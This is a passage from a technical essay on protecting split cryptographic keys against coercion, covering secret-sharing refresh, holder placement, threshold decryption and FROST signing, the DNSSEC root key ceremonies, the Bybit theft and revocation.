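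The dealer can also publish values that let anyone check a share. In the example he would publish *g*^11 and *g*^5, where *g* belongs to a mathematical group whose exponents wrap round at 17. Holder 2 checks that *g*^4 equals *g*^11 × (*g*^5)^2, which is *g*^21 and equals *g*^4 because 21 wraps round to 4. With numbers of realistic size, nobody can feasibly work back from *g*^11 to 11. But a coercer can run the same check on a share he has extracted and discover whether the holder lied.

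The dealer has the whole secret, and so does any machine that recombines the shares. *Mind the Gap* (Kacsmar, Komlo and colleagues, 2020) studies how people use secret sharing in practice and points out that the dealer must delete the secret, the random coefficients and everyone else's shares. Otherwise, a coercer can seize the dealer's laptop instead of pursuing the holders. Other protocols let holders generate a key without a dealer and sign with it without assembling it.

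### Refreshing the shares

A patient coercer can collect shares one at a time, perhaps taking one from a holder this year and another from a former employee the next. *Proactive Secret Sharing* (Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues, 1995) describes how to stop this by replacing all the shares at regular intervals. The holders add a random polynomial whose value at *x* = 0 is zero, which changes every share without changing the secret.

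In the example, the holders might add 3*x*. The line becomes 11 + 8*x*.

| Holder | Old share | Added | New share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 1 |

Any two new shares still give 11. But suppose the coercer took 16 from holder 1 before the refresh and 10 from holder 2 after it. He finds a slope of 10 − 16 = −6, which is 11 modulo 17, and computes the secret as 16 − 11 = 5, which is wrong. Because he does not know what the holders added, he learns nothing about the real secret from the mixed pair.

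No single person should know what the holders added to their shares. In the protocol of Herzberg and colleagues, every participant picks a random polynomial and privately sends each of the others one value from it. Each participant then adds the values received to their old share. Kacsmar and colleagues simplify this by letting one participant issue the whole update, which the others can apply when they come online. This is more practical for people who are rarely available at the same time, but weaker against coercion. If holder 2 issued the update and still remembers 3*x*, a coercer who already has holder 1's old share can convert 16 into 2 and combine it with holder 2's new share. It is better to have several holders contribute to the update.

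Any *t* of the old shares can still recover the secret, so at most *t* − 1 may survive anywhere, including in backups. At least *n* − *t* + 1 holders must therefore erase theirs, which means two holders in a 2-of-3 split and three in a 3-of-5 split. A share that the coercer has already copied does not count as erased, even if its holder later erases it. Kacsmar and colleagues assume that participants can erase data securely and warn that many of the security properties fail if they cannot.

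Herzberg and colleagues give the example of a secret that lives for five years. If the shares are refreshed weekly, an attacker has one week rather than five years to reach enough shareholders. Suppose a hostile service has one team that needs three weeks to extract a share quietly. The team can collect 17 shares in a year, but never two between one weekly refresh and the next. Refreshing is particularly useful when the service has already stolen the ciphertext, because it keeps protecting the old key.

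The calculation assumes that the coercer loses control of each victim before the next refresh. Herzberg and colleagues had servers in mind and assume that an administrator can remove an intruder by rebooting. A blackmailed employee, however, remains under the coercer's control after a refresh. He will receive a new share each time and hand it over, so the coercer can keep adding victims until he controls *t* of them. Refreshing makes old copies useless, but the company still needs a way to discover that a holder is under pressure.

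A holder coerced during a refresh gives up both the old and the new share, so Herzberg and colleagues count that holder as compromised in both periods. Nikov, Nikova and Preneel (2007) assume a stronger attacker. In *On Proactive Verifiable Secret Sharing Schemes*, they present attacks on refreshes that add a sharing of zero, and conclude that neither this method nor the main alternative is secure against an attacker who moves between participants. Kacsmar and colleagues note that under a similarly strong model, *t* − 1 corrupted participants may be enough to compromise the secret. A cautious designer can therefore set the threshold one higher than the specification seems to require.

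The 1995 protocol requires *t* − 1 to be less than half of *n*, so that the honest participants can always recover the secret, even when *t* − 1 others are hostile. A 3-of-5 split meets this condition, but a 5-of-7 split does not, because four hostile holders would leave only three honest ones, too few to recover the secret. *Brief Announcement*, a later paper on refreshing shares when most participants are dishonest, addresses such cases.

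If an engineer leaves with a working share, the remaining holders can also refresh without him so that his share no longer works with theirs. *Mobile Proactive Secret Sharing* (Schultz, 2007) describes a way to move the secret to an entirely new group and change the threshold at the same time. Schultz warns that a naive transfer can reveal the secret if the old and new groups together contain too many compromised members. For a higher threshold to improve security, holders must also erase their old shares. If a company moves from 3-of-5 to 4-of-7 and three of the old shares still exist, those three can still reconstruct the secret.

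### How many holders

In a *t*-of-*n* split, a coercer must compromise *t* holders to get the secret, or destroy or block *n* − *t* + 1 shares to keep the owner from using it. These two numbers add up to *n* + 1, so with a fixed number of holders, raising *t* by one makes disclosure harder by one holder and loss easier by one share. Shamir recommends *n* = 2*t* − 1, which makes the two numbers equal, as in 2-of-3, 3-of-5 and 4-of-7.

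To compare splits, suppose that each holder has an illustrative 5 per cent chance of being coerced over some period and a separate 5 per cent chance of losing their share, and that these risks are independent between holders. In a 3-of-5 split there are ten ways to choose three holders, so the chance that exactly three are coerced is 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95², or 0.113 per cent. Adding the chances of four and five gives a 0.116 per cent chance that at least three are coerced.

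| Split | Holders to compromise | Holders to destroy or block | Chance of compromise | Chance of loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One holder | 1 | 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 3-of-3 | 3 | 1 | 0.01% | 14% |
| 2-of-3 | 2 | 2 | 0.73% | 0.73% |
| 2-of-6 | 2 | 5 | 3.3% | 0.0002% |
| 3-of-5 | 3 | 3 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 4-of-7 | 4 | 4 | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| 5-of-7 | 5 | 3 | 0.0006% | 0.38% |

Distrust recommends at least 2-of-3 and lists 3-of-5, 2-of-6 and 5-of-7 as more resilient options. But on these assumptions, a coercer is more than four times as likely to get the secret under 2-of-6 as under 2-of-3. Although both have a wrench factor of 2, six holders give the coercer more people to choose from, so adding holders improves secrecy only if the threshold also rises.

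The choice between 4-of-7 and 5-of-7 depends on whether the owner fears disclosure more than loss. The group protecting the names of dissidents might choose 5-of-7, while a company whose only copy of a valuable model depends on the key might choose 4-of-7. In either case, the threshold must be higher than the number of holders the threat specification assumes a coercer can reach, so an owner who assumes three needs a threshold of at least four.

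Requiring every holder gives the most secrecy for a given number of people, but the secret is lost if any one of them loses their share. In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research held an online election in which three trustees each held part of the key needed to decrypt the result. All three had to take part, so that no two could collude to read the votes. One of them, Moti Yung, lost his private key. The association had to void the election, as Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* reports, and immediately started a new one. heise online's *WTF* remarks that the cryptographers evidently considered collusion a much greater risk than locking themselves out. Yung is one of the inventors of share refreshing, so even an expert in the field can lose a key. A 2-of-3 split would have survived the loss, but two trustees could then have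 read the votes.

Sunder, a secret-sharing tool that the Freedom of the Press Foundation made for journalists, does not split files over one megabyte. For larger files, the user encrypts the file and splits the key instead, as an AI developer would have to do with a model. This adds another way to lose the secret. Kacsmar and colleagues point out that an attacker who wants to destroy it can ignore the holders and delete the encrypted file. They suggest giving each holder a copy of that file. For terabytes of model weights, this would mean guarding several copies in different places, and each copy would give a thief another chance to obtain the ciphertext.

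### Holders who fall together

The probabilities in the table assume that holders are coerced independently, which is unlikely if they work in the same office. Suppose there is also a 1 per cent chance that the coercer captures all of them in a single event, such as a raid on a company retreat. The chance of compromise then rises from 0.12 to 1.11 per cent for the 3-of-5 split and from 0.0006 to 1.00 per cent for the 5-of-7 split. The 5-of-7 split goes from being almost 200 times safer against coercion than the 3-of-5 split to being only about a tenth safer. If the event also leaves the holders unable to act for the owner, the chance of loss is 1.11 per cent for 3-of-5 and 1.37 per cent for 5-of-7.

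Separating the holders reduces the risk of compromise much more than adding holders does. If the company halves the chance of a joint seizure, the 3-of-5 risk falls to 0.62 per cent, whereas moving to 5-of-7 with everyone in the same place lowers it only to 1.00 per cent.

Multichain, a service for moving cryptocurrency between blockchains, collapsed in 2023 because its split key depended on one man. Its servers each held a share of the key and used the shares jointly, a method called multi-party computation, but they all ran under the personal cloud account of the chief executive, known as Zhaojun. Chinese police detained him on 21 May and took his computers, phones, hardware wallets and recovery phrases, according to Blockworks' *Multichain*. The Block's *Multichain ceases operations as CEO's sister is detained in China* reports that the people who normally signed transactions then lost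 their access. The police also detained his sister.

Multichain's wrench factor was 1 and its bus factor was 0, regardless of how many shares the software had created. A security researcher told DL News that outsiders could easily have discovered that the service relied on a single cloud account or legal entity. The sources do not establish that the police wanted the keys, so the case is better evidence of hidden dependence than of deliberate coercion. These field cases mostly show how owners undermine their own thresholds, and none shows a coercer giving up because a key was split.

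### Where to put the holders

To guard against most of these dangers, no single coercer or accident should be able to reach *t* holders, which would compromise the key, or *n* − *t* + 1, which would block it. The most holders that one coercer or accident can safely reach is therefore the smaller of *t* − 1 and *n* − *t*. This is one holder in a 2-of-3 split, two in 3-of-5, three in 4-of-7 and two in 5-of-7. To keep any one government from controlling or blocking the key, a 5-of-7 split needs holders in at least four countries, while a 4-of-7 split needs them in at least three.

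The rule applies to everything the holders might have in common:

- A holder counts towards every country where a government can reach him or his close relatives. Countries that readily enforce each other's orders should count as one.
- Employees of one company share a chief executive, who can order them all to approve. Some holders could work for an outside law firm or another independent organization, provided that the company cannot simply instruct them. If two such organizations merge, the company has to count again.
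- Holders should not take the same flight or attend the same conference in numbers above the limit, and they should not normally carry their shares abroad.
- Spouses, siblings and close friends count as one holder, because threatening one puts pressure on the other.
- Holders whose shares depend on the same cloud account, device model or software count together too, since one password or one flaw may expose them all.

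A company that accepts orders from its own courts can relax the limit for its home country, but it should keep the limit for every other country and for criminals everywhere.

In *Horcruxes for Everyone*, Hörandner and Rabensteiner suggest organizing shareholders in a hierarchy by legal system, industry and social ties, so that the owner can see which shares a new law or software flaw affects. The split itself can also follow this hierarchy. For example, the dealer might split a key 2-of-3 among three countries, then split each country's share 2-of-3 among local holders. A coercer then needs at least four of the nine holders, two in each of two countries. Five are not enough if three live in one country and one in each of the others. With a plain 4-of-9 split, any four holders are enough. The drawback is that the owner loses the key if two holders disappear in each of two countries, whereas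 the plain split survives the loss of any five.

Travel rules are hardest to keep when the holders have to meet. A recovery that requires their physical presence puts *t* of them in one place, where a coercer could capture them together. Distrust has participants choose the venue immediately before a ceremony, and allows a forest, a bus or even a Ferris wheel. The stated reason is to give spies no time to install equipment, but choosing late also makes an ambush harder. Holders can do routine refreshes without meeting, by sending each other the updates.

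Secret sharing can also protect a traveller who has to carry the data. Under the Shatter Secrets protocol, the owner encrypts a device before crossing a border and sends shares of the key to friends at the destination. He cannot unlock the device at the border, although officials can still confiscate it. After arriving, he visits enough of the friends and taps their phones to collect the shares. The protocol also encrypts the shares with a key on another of the owner's devices, so the friends cannot recover the data by themselves.

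#### A person and a place

A share kept at home is available to anyone who breaks in at night. Distrust separates the person from the place with two sets of keys. An *operator key* belongs to a person and sits on a smart card that he keeps in a personal safe or vault. A *location key* sits on another card in a guarded storage facility. To recover a share, the participants go through these steps:

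1. The operator uses his card to decrypt the PIN of the location card.
2. He gets access to the facility, which must be able to require more than one person for entry.
3. The location card, unlocked with the PIN, decrypts the share.
4. The team repeats this for enough shares to rebuild the secret.

A kidnapper who holds an operator at home can get the operator card, which deliberately uses a factory-default PIN, but he cannot get the share without the location card. He has to take the operator to the vault, wait for it to open, pass an identity check and perhaps find a second person. The storage sites must be in different geographic areas and should have different owners, so he has to make a separate trip for each share. These steps give the company more time to notice that someone is missing.

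The arrangement costs money and creates more things to lose. Distrust recommends two cards for every key, preferably from different manufacturers, so three operators with two keys each need twelve cards. One of its playbooks calls for backing up the words that generate the location key, encrypted to the operator key. This backup needs a separate vault, because anyone with the backup and the operator's card can recreate the location key without entering the vault where that key is kept.

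### Hiding the holders

A coercer cannot visit people he cannot identify, which is a good reason to keep the holders' names secret. Secrecy matters more against a coercer who picks his victims one by one and uses what each tells him. Bellare and Rogaway call this a dynamic adversary, as opposed to a static one, who must choose all his victims at the start. If every holder knows the other six, the first victim can be forced to name them all, but the coercer has to work harder for each name when holders know only a contact procedure.

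Ordinary good practice, however, is to record who took part. Distrust's template for a ceremony log includes the full legal name of everyone present and the exact location, down to the room. This lets an auditor confirm that real, independent people took part, but it also gives anyone who steals the log a list of targets. Without names, outsiders can't tell whether a company has seven holders in four countries or one chief executive with all seven cards, which Multichain's customers would have benefited from knowing.

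Secrecy also makes recovery more dangerous for the owner. Kacsmar and colleagues describe a former employee who asks an old colleague for a share, and note that plain secret sharing cannot stop him. Holders have to authenticate each other and decide whether a request is legitimate, which is harder among strangers. Someone must also know how to reach all the holders, which makes that person an attractive target.

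Hiding who the holders are can also put bystanders at risk. A coercer may go after whoever looks most like a holder, such as a founder or the head of security, and that person may be unable to comply or to prove that they can't.

The best compromise is for the company to keep the holders' names secret but publish the threshold and the limits on placement, so that a coercer knows that no one person can comply. An independent auditor can meet the holders, check the limits and sign a public statement that the company has met them. The company can encrypt the full log and split the log's key among people who are not holders. A capable intelligence service will still learn the names before long, since colleagues notice who attends ceremonies, so the threshold should be high enough to work even if the coercer has the complete list.

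### When members disappear

Some owners insist on unanimous control but do not want to lose everything if one of them dies. Hacking Distributed's *Paralysis Proofs*, a blog post by researchers who designed a solution, describes three business partners who share a large amount of Bitcoin and want to spend it only if all three agree. But if two partners can gain access when the third is missing, they can pretend that he is missing. Secret sharing alone cannot resolve this, because a rule that lets two of three recover the key is a 2-of-3 split.

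The researchers make absence provable by giving a spending key to a program running in Intel's SGX, a protected area of a processor that is meant to keep its contents secret even from the computer's owner. If two partners claim that the third has disappeared, the program prepares a challenge, which is a tiny Bitcoin payment (0.00001 bitcoin in their example). The accused partner can spend it at once with his own key, which shows that he is still there and cancels the claim. If he does nothing until the network has added 144 blocks, about 24 hours, the program's signature becomes valid and the other two gain control of the money. The challenge is on the public blockchain, so the accusers cannot hide it from him.

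The same method could control a decryption key. The program could raise the threshold after a vote without relying on anyone to erase old shares, because the holders would never have had shares that could recover the key on their own.

Under coercion, however, a missing response may mean that someone is detaining the holder. In a plain 3-of-3 split, a coercer has to make all three partners cooperate. With a paralysis proof, he has to make only two cooperate and keep the third silent for a day, which is easier. The timeout should therefore be considerably longer than the longest detention in the threat specification, and the challenge should alert people other than the missing partner. A response is also weak evidence that a partner will cooperate, because a coercer who wants to block access can force his captive to answer every challenge, and a partner who refuses to cooperate can answer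 them freely. The basic design addresses lost keys but not such refusals.

The basic design also lets the program's key spend all the money, so anyone who extracts it from SGX needs no partners. Hacking Distributed proposes a safer variant, a 3-of-4 split in which the program holds the fourth share and releases it only after a partner fails to respond. If SGX fails, an attacker with the program's share still needs two of the partners, so the wrench factor falls from three to two. This is the tradeoff for keeping the money accessible after one partner dies.

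## Generating and using a key that nobody holds whole

With secret sharing, the key is still whole when the dealer splits it and when somebody recombines the shares. At either moment, a coercer can force whoever is present to keep a copy, so the wrench factor is 1 no matter how many people hold shares.

Threshold cryptography closes both gaps. The holders generate the key together as separate pieces, and later use those pieces to decrypt or sign without ever combining them.

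### Generating the key in pieces

In *distributed key generation*, every holder acts as the dealer of a small part of the key. Suppose three people want a 2-of-3 split, again modulo 17.

1. Each holder picks a random line and keeps it secret.
2. Each publishes *g* raised to the line's two coefficients, using the same *g* as in the dealer's share checks.
3. Each privately sends the other two holders one point on the line.
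4. Each checks the points received against the published values. Holder 2 gets 11 from holder 1 and confirms that *g*^11 equals *g*^3 × (*g*^4)^2.
5. Each adds up the points received, including their own, keeps the total as their share and erases the rest.

| Line chosen by | Line | Point for holder 1 | Point for holder 2 | Point for holder 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holder 1 | 3 + 4*x* | 7 | 11 | 15 |
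| Holder 2 | 6 + 10*x* | 16 | 9 | 2 |
| Holder 3 | 2 + 8*x* | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| Share (total) | | 16 | 4 | 9 |

These are the same shares a dealer would produce from the line 11 + 5*x*. The secret is 3 + 6 + 2 = 11, but nobody has added those three numbers. Anyone can multiply the published values *g*^3, *g*^6 and *g*^2 to get *g*^11, which is the public key. A coercer who captures holder 1 during the procedure learns one of the three numbers and one point on each of the other two lines, so every secret is still possible.

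A dishonest participant could wait for the others to publish, then choose a line that steers the result. To make this harder, the participants first exchange *commitments*, values that fix each person's choice without revealing it. A simple commitment is a hash (a short fingerprint) of the choice together with a random number. The participants reveal their choices only after everyone has sent a commitment.

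Most research on this subject concerns public-key systems, in which anyone can encrypt. *Trustless Distributed Symmetric-key Encryption* (Le Mouël, Godon and colleagues, 2024) covers a system in which encryption, as well as decryption, requires a threshold of participants. An earlier design, DiSE, needed a trusted third party to set up the keys, and anyone who compromised that party at the right time got everything. Le Mouël and colleagues replaced the third party with a joint procedure and tested it in Python. Setup took moderately longer, but encryption and decryption were as fast as before.

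Their procedure does not exclude a participant who misbehaves, because someone left out would have no assurance that the key was random. A coercer who controls one participant can therefore stop the key from being generated. This does little harm, since the key does not protect anything yet and the company can start again with someone else. More seriously, their security proof covers only a static adversary, who picks all his victims in advance.

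### Decrypting without assembling the key

Boneh, Partap and Rotem give the usual definition of threshold decryption in *Accountability for Misbehavior in Threshold Decryption via Threshold Traitor Tracing*. Each holder applies their key share to a ciphertext and produces a *decryption share*. A *combiner*, which can be an ordinary computer, collects *t* decryption shares and turns them into the readable message.

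In the example, suppose that a company encrypts a data key to the public key *g*^11. The encrypting machine picks a random number, say 10, publishes *g*^10 and masks the data key with (*g*^11)^10. That is *g*^110, or *g*^8 after wrapping round. To decrypt, the holders have to compute *g*^8 from *g*^10:

- Holder 1 raises *g*^10 to the power of their share, 16, and gets *g*^7.
- Holder 2 raises *g*^10 to the power of 4 and gets *g*^6.
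- The combiner squares the first result and divides by the second. Since 2 × 7 − 6 = 8, this gives *g*^8, which removes the mask.

The combiner uses the multipliers 2 and −1 because, on any straight line, twice the value at 1 minus the value at 2 gives the value at 0. The same sum on the key shares would give 2 × 16 − 4 = 28, which is 11 modulo 17, but no machine ever performs it.

A decryption share works for only one ciphertext. A coercer who forces two holders to decrypt one file has to force them again for the next, whereas a recombined key would open every file. Holders can attach a proof that their decryption share is correct, which helps the combiner reject bad shares. But a coercer can use the proof to check whether his captive has complied, as he can with published checks on key shares.

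Threshold decryption protects the wrapping key, but the data key still appears whole on the combiner, as does anything the combiner decrypts with it. If one administrator controls that machine, a coercer can wait for a legitimate decryption and force the administrator to copy the result. The company has to guard the combiner as carefully as it would have guarded the recombined wrapping key, although a thief who breaks into it gets one data key rather than the key that wraps them all.

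### Signing with FROST

Threshold signing works similarly, and its output is safe to publish. FROST is a widely used example. Connolly, Komlo and colleagues (2024) specify it in RFC 9591, *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures*, an informational document from the Internet Research Task Force.

FROST produces Schnorr signatures. An ordinary Schnorr signer picks a random one-time number *k*, called a *nonce*, and computes *R* = *g*^*k*. The signer hashes *R*, the public key and the message to get a challenge *c*, then computes *z* = *k* + *c* × secret. The signature consists of *R* and *z*. Anyone can check that *g*^*z* = *R* × (public key)^*c*.

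In FROST, holders 1 and 2 sign in two rounds:

1. Each picks two nonces and publishes *g* raised to each of them. Holder 1 picks 2 and 5, and holder 2 picks 7 and 1.
2. A coordinator sends both holders the message and the list of published values. Each holder hashes these, together with a holder's number, to get that holder's *binding factor*. Suppose the factors are 2 and 6.
3. Each multiplies their second nonce by their factor and adds the first. Holder 1 gets 2 + 2 × 5 = 12 and holder 2 gets 7 + 6 × 1 = 13. Together they make 25, or 8 modulo 17. Neither holder knows the other's part, but both can compute *R* = *g*^8 from the published values.
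4. Both compute the challenge, say 3, and make a partial signature with the multipliers 2 and −1. Holder 1 gets 12 + 3 × 2 × 16 = 108, which is 6. Holder 2 gets 13 − 3 × 4 = 1.
5. The coordinator adds 6 and 1 to get *z* = 7. A signer with the whole key would have computed 8 + 3 × 11 = 41, which is also 7.

The binding factor ties each partial signature to one message and one group of signers, so a coercer can't combine what he extracted in one session with partial signatures from another. The nonces need as much protection as the share, because a device that uses the same nonces for several messages reveals its share. A coercer who can force a holder to sign may therefore also learn the share if he can restore the signing computer from a backup and make it repeat old nonces.

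*FROST Interactive Explainer* says that the finished signature is indistinguishable from a regular Schnorr signature. Existing software can therefore verify it without changes, and outsiders cannot tell which holders took part. This helps keep the holders' names secret, but it also means that an investigator can't tell from the signature alone who approved it.

A company that uses FROST may still rely on a trusted dealer, who generates the whole key and splits it into shares. RFC 9591 leaves key generation outside the signing protocol and describes the dealer method in an appendix, so buyers should ask how a product creates its shares. If a signer drops out after the first round, the others have to start again, so a coercer who holds one signer captive can delay signing.

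The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has been preparing a call for threshold schemes, with drafts published in January 2023 and March 2025. The call covers threshold versions of algorithms that NIST already specifies, as well as newer kinds of cryptography. NIST intends to gather schemes for public analysis, which may later lead to recommendations. A vendor's submission to the call is therefore not evidence of NIST approval as of 2026.

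### A ceremony in practice

The best-documented ceremonies for a shared key protect the root of DNSSEC. The domain name system (DNS) translates names such as example.org into numerical addresses, and DNSSEC adds signatures so that *resolvers*, the servers that look up addresses for users, can reject false answers. The signatures form a chain that starts from a single *root key signing key*. About four times a year, its operators use it to sign the working keys that another company, Verisign, uses to sign the root's records.

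Public Technical Identifiers (PTI), an affiliate of the internet coordinating body ICANN, manages the root key under the name IANA. PTI keeps the key at two sites, in Culpeper, Virginia, and El Segundo, California. Its *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025) requires at least seven people from several roles to take part in any use of the key.

| Role | What the person controls | Number needed |
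|---|---|---|
| Ceremony administrator | The script, and a guard key to the deposit boxes | 1 |
| Internal witness | Entry to the safe room, jointly with the administrator | 1 |
| First safe controller | The combination of the safe that holds the HSMs | 1 of 2 |
| Second safe controller | The combination of the safe that holds the deposit boxes | 1 of 2 |
| Crypto officer | A physical key to one box, which contains a credential for the HSM | 3 of 7 |
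| Recovery key share holder | A share of the key that encrypts the backups | 5 of 7, for recovery only |

The crypto officers and recovery holders come from the internet's technical community and have no affiliation with PTI, ICANN or Verisign. Each site has its own seven officers, and both sites share the same seven recovery holders. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022), since superseded, states that no contract obliges these outsiders to perform their duties. This helps against coercion because an ICANN executive under pressure cannot simply order them to attend.

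A signing ceremony goes roughly as follows:

1. Staff prepare a detailed script. They also hash Verisign's request and verify it with Verisign through a separate channel, such as a telephone call.
2. The administrator and the witness enter the safe room together and escort the safe controllers, who open the two safes.
3. At least three crypto officers open their boxes. Each box takes both the officer's key and the administrator's.
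4. The officers insert their credentials into the HSM one at a time and enter a PIN, which activates the root key.
5. Staff load the request. A Verisign representative whom the participants know reads out its hash, in person or over a loudspeaker, or the signing system checks that the request follows from the previous one.
6. The HSM signs. Staff export the result, switch off the HSM and return everything to the safes.
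7. Staff review the logs and send copies to an outside storage site.

The operators generate a new root key inside an HSM, so the whole key exists inside the device. The administrator's team announces the key's hash to the witnesses and sends encrypted copies of the key to the other site by courier. Unlike FROST, which splits the key itself, this arrangement divides permission to use the key, so an attacker who could break into a stolen HSM would not need the officers.

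PTI calculates that, if 5 per cent of the participants are dishonest, the chance of finding a group able to collude to misuse the key is less than one in a million. The figure holds for a site with two people in each of the four staff roles. The chance that at least one of the two people in a role is dishonest is 9.75 per cent, and the chance that at least three of seven officers are dishonest is 0.38 per cent. Multiplying 0.0975⁴ by 0.0038 gives about one in three million.

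This calculation treats the seven people as independent, but four of them are ICANN staff, and a coercer with power over ICANN could control them together. If a court or a frightened executive can direct the staff, only the three officers still have to be coerced separately, and on the same assumptions the chance is about one in 270. That is still much better than a single holder, but the outsiders supply most of the resistance to coercion despite being a minority of the people required.

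#### Failures and a change of key

In February 2020, staff preparing for a ceremony in California found that a safe's lock had failed. They postponed the ceremony from 12 February, and a locksmith drilled the safe open. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies* dates the ceremony to 16 February, 45 days before the new signatures would come into use. The 2022 procedure requires at least 33 days, so the schedule allowed for the delay. The drilling also shows that a safe only delays someone with tools and time, including the owner's staff.

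The pandemic caused a longer disruption and, according to ICANN, temporarily forced the operators to hold ceremonies with remote-only attendance. IANA's list shows that the April 2020 ceremony produced signatures for three quarters instead of one, which allowed the operators to skip the next two ceremonies. Signing in advance helped availability, but the unused signatures are valuable and someone has to guard them. PTI's rules require the operator to withhold such signatures until the period they cover approaches.

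The DNS root began signing with the new key at 14:00 UTC on 11 October 2026, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from JPRS, the registry for Japan's .jp domain. The notice reports ICANN's announcement that the change went as planned, although ICANN was assessing reports that some systems were affected. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) describes the change as the second since DNSSEC began, after one in 2018 that went less smoothly.

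The operators had generated the new key in April 2024 and published it in January 2025. Resolvers that update automatically trust a new key only after seeing it for 30 days, so a forger would have to keep up the deception for a month. ICANN says that more than 95 per cent of the resolvers that report their status had adopted the key before the switch. The operators will revoke the old key on 11 January 2027 and plan to delete it that April.

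IANA reports that the root key passed its sixteenth consecutive audit without exceptions for the period ending in November 2025. Such an audit can show that people followed the procedure, but not how the seven would behave if someone threatened their families.

### When enough holders approve

Threshold cryptography makes disclosing a key much harder, but *t* coerced holders can still decrypt a file or sign hostile code together without revealing the key, and any signature they produce will be valid. Designers therefore need controls that limit what a quorum can do even when every approval is genuine.

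Delays are the simplest safeguard. The system accepts an approved request, notifies everyone concerned and waits before acting on it. A delay of this kind stopped two of the wrench attacks that Ordekian and colleagues studied. A company might choose 48 hours to protect against kidnappers who can hold people for a day. The delay helps only if someone outside the coercer's control learns of the request and can stop it. Notifying that person matters more than the length of the delay when the coercer is a patient intelligence service.

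The delay must be enforced where coerced holders cannot bypass it. If they can produce a valid signature at once, the machines that receive it must enforce the wait. For decryption, the wait must come before the holders' devices release their decryption shares. The company must also decide who can cancel a request. If any one holder can, a coercer can block use of the key by forcing one person. A compromise is to let one person impose a short pause but require several to cancel the request.

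A key can be limited to specific purposes. PTI allows the root key only to sign the root's set of keys and to prove that the operator has the root key. No signature may be valid for more than 21 days or expire more than 180 days ahead, except in disaster recovery. A coercer who forced a whole ceremony under these rules would get a limited set of statements that soon expire. But he can order his captives to ignore a limit that is written only in a policy, so the HSM itself should refuse any other kind of request, and changing its rules should take more people than an ordinary signature. The HSM should enforce a limit on the number of files that holders can decrypt in a day in the same way.

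#### Bybit and the signers' screens

On 21 February 2025, thieves stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, the largest such theft on record. The FBI attributed it to North Korea. Several people had to approve each transfer from the wallet through a web page run by another company, Safe. Nobody is known to have coerced these signers. The attackers had broken into a Safe developer's computer and changed the code that the page sent to Bybit.

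The page showed the signers, who included Bybit's chief executive, a routine transfer between the exchange's own wallets. The request that reached their signing devices instead replaced the program that ran the wallet, giving the attackers control. The devices didn't display the request in an easily understandable form, so the signers relied on the page. All the signatures were genuine, and none of the private keys leaked.

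A coercer can also use the method behind this theft. If every signer relies on one web page, he can force a developer to change the page so that it shows them false information. The wrench factor is then 1, whatever the threshold. The developer may not even work for the coercer's target.

The usual defence is an *independent display*. The signing device, or a second computer with different software, uses the request itself to work out what it will do and shows the signer the result in plain language. Reading a hash aloud, as Verisign's representative does, serves a similar purpose if the expected hash comes from a separate source. If the same compromised page supplies both the request and the hash, they will match. These checks don't stop a signer from knowingly approving a request under duress, but they mean a coercer has to reach *t* signers instead of one programmer.

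#### Public logs

A public log makes it hard to use a forced signature secretly. The signers submit each signature, or its hash, to a log that anyone can read, and receiving machines refuse signatures without proof that the log contains them. The log hashes its entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until a single value represents the whole record. Proving that one of a million entries is present takes about 20 hashes. Changing an old entry would change the final value, which observers have already saved.

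A coercer could force the log's operator to show one version of the record to the target and another to everyone else. Receiving machines can guard against this by requiring several independent organizations to sign the same final value. Logs detect misuse but do not stop it, so they work best with a delay that gives people time to read the entry. Logs also make secret legal orders harder to carry out, since people will question an entry that nobody can explain. Decryption leaves no public trace by itself, so logging it requires the holders' devices to produce decryption shares only after the request appears in the record.

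### What revocation can repair

If holders wrongly refuse to sign, the company can ask them again the next day, so the refusal usually just causes a delay. A signature obtained by force is much harder to undo. The coercer can copy it and present it to any machine that trusts the key, and a machine that installs hostile code may leak its secrets within minutes. A company should therefore generally set a high threshold for signing and accept that it will sometimes have to wait for absent holders.

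*Revocation* tells other machines to stop accepting a signature or a key. If the holders only misused the key, the company can revoke the signature and keep the key. If the key may have leaked, the company has to revoke it and persuade everyone to trust a new one. Neither step recovers stolen money or data, or protects ciphertext the coercer has already copied.

Old signatures also become harder to trust once a key is compromised. Suppose a coercer gets the key in June and the company revokes it in July. The company wants customers to keep trusting signatures made before June, but the coercer can backdate new ones. Customers therefore need evidence of when a signature was made from a source other than the signer, such as a public log.

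Revocation is also slow when each machine has to be updated separately. For the DNSSEC root, PTI promises to publish an interim key within 48 hours of an emergency. If the operators have lost the old key, the community gets at least 30 days' notice to install the replacement, and any resolver that misses the change stops working. In a planned change, IANA's procedure lets the operators postpone or reverse every phase until they revoke the old key.

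Signatures that expire quickly avoid part of this problem, because a machine that never receives the revocation will still stop accepting them. However, the holders must sign more often, and a coercer who keeps them apart for long enough can shut the system down. A company can also require fewer people to suspend a key than to use it, for instance two of seven to suspend and five to sign. This is sensible where a false alarm does little harm, but it makes sabotage easier where suspension would halt an essential service.

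### Tracing the holders who gave up their shares

After a leak, a company will want to know whose shares the attacker used, but finding the shares may not answer this. In the 2-of-3 example, holders 1 and 2 can work out that the line has a slope of 5 and compute holder 3's share, 9. They can then give the attacker that share in place of one of their own, which implicates an innocent holder. They can also give the attacker the secret itself, 11, which doesn't identify anyone.

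*Traitor tracing* is meant to identify the source of a leak from a working decryption program, or *decoder*. Cryptographers first developed it for systems in which every participant can decrypt alone, such as DVD players. In one such scheme, each participant has a long code of zeros and ones, and each digit determines which of two keys he receives for that position. A normal message uses one position, and either of that position's keys can decrypt it. To test a pirate decoder, the investigator encrypts a different message to each key, and the decoder's output shows which key it contains. After testing enough positions, the investigator can use the pattern of keys to identify at least one person who contributed to the decoder.

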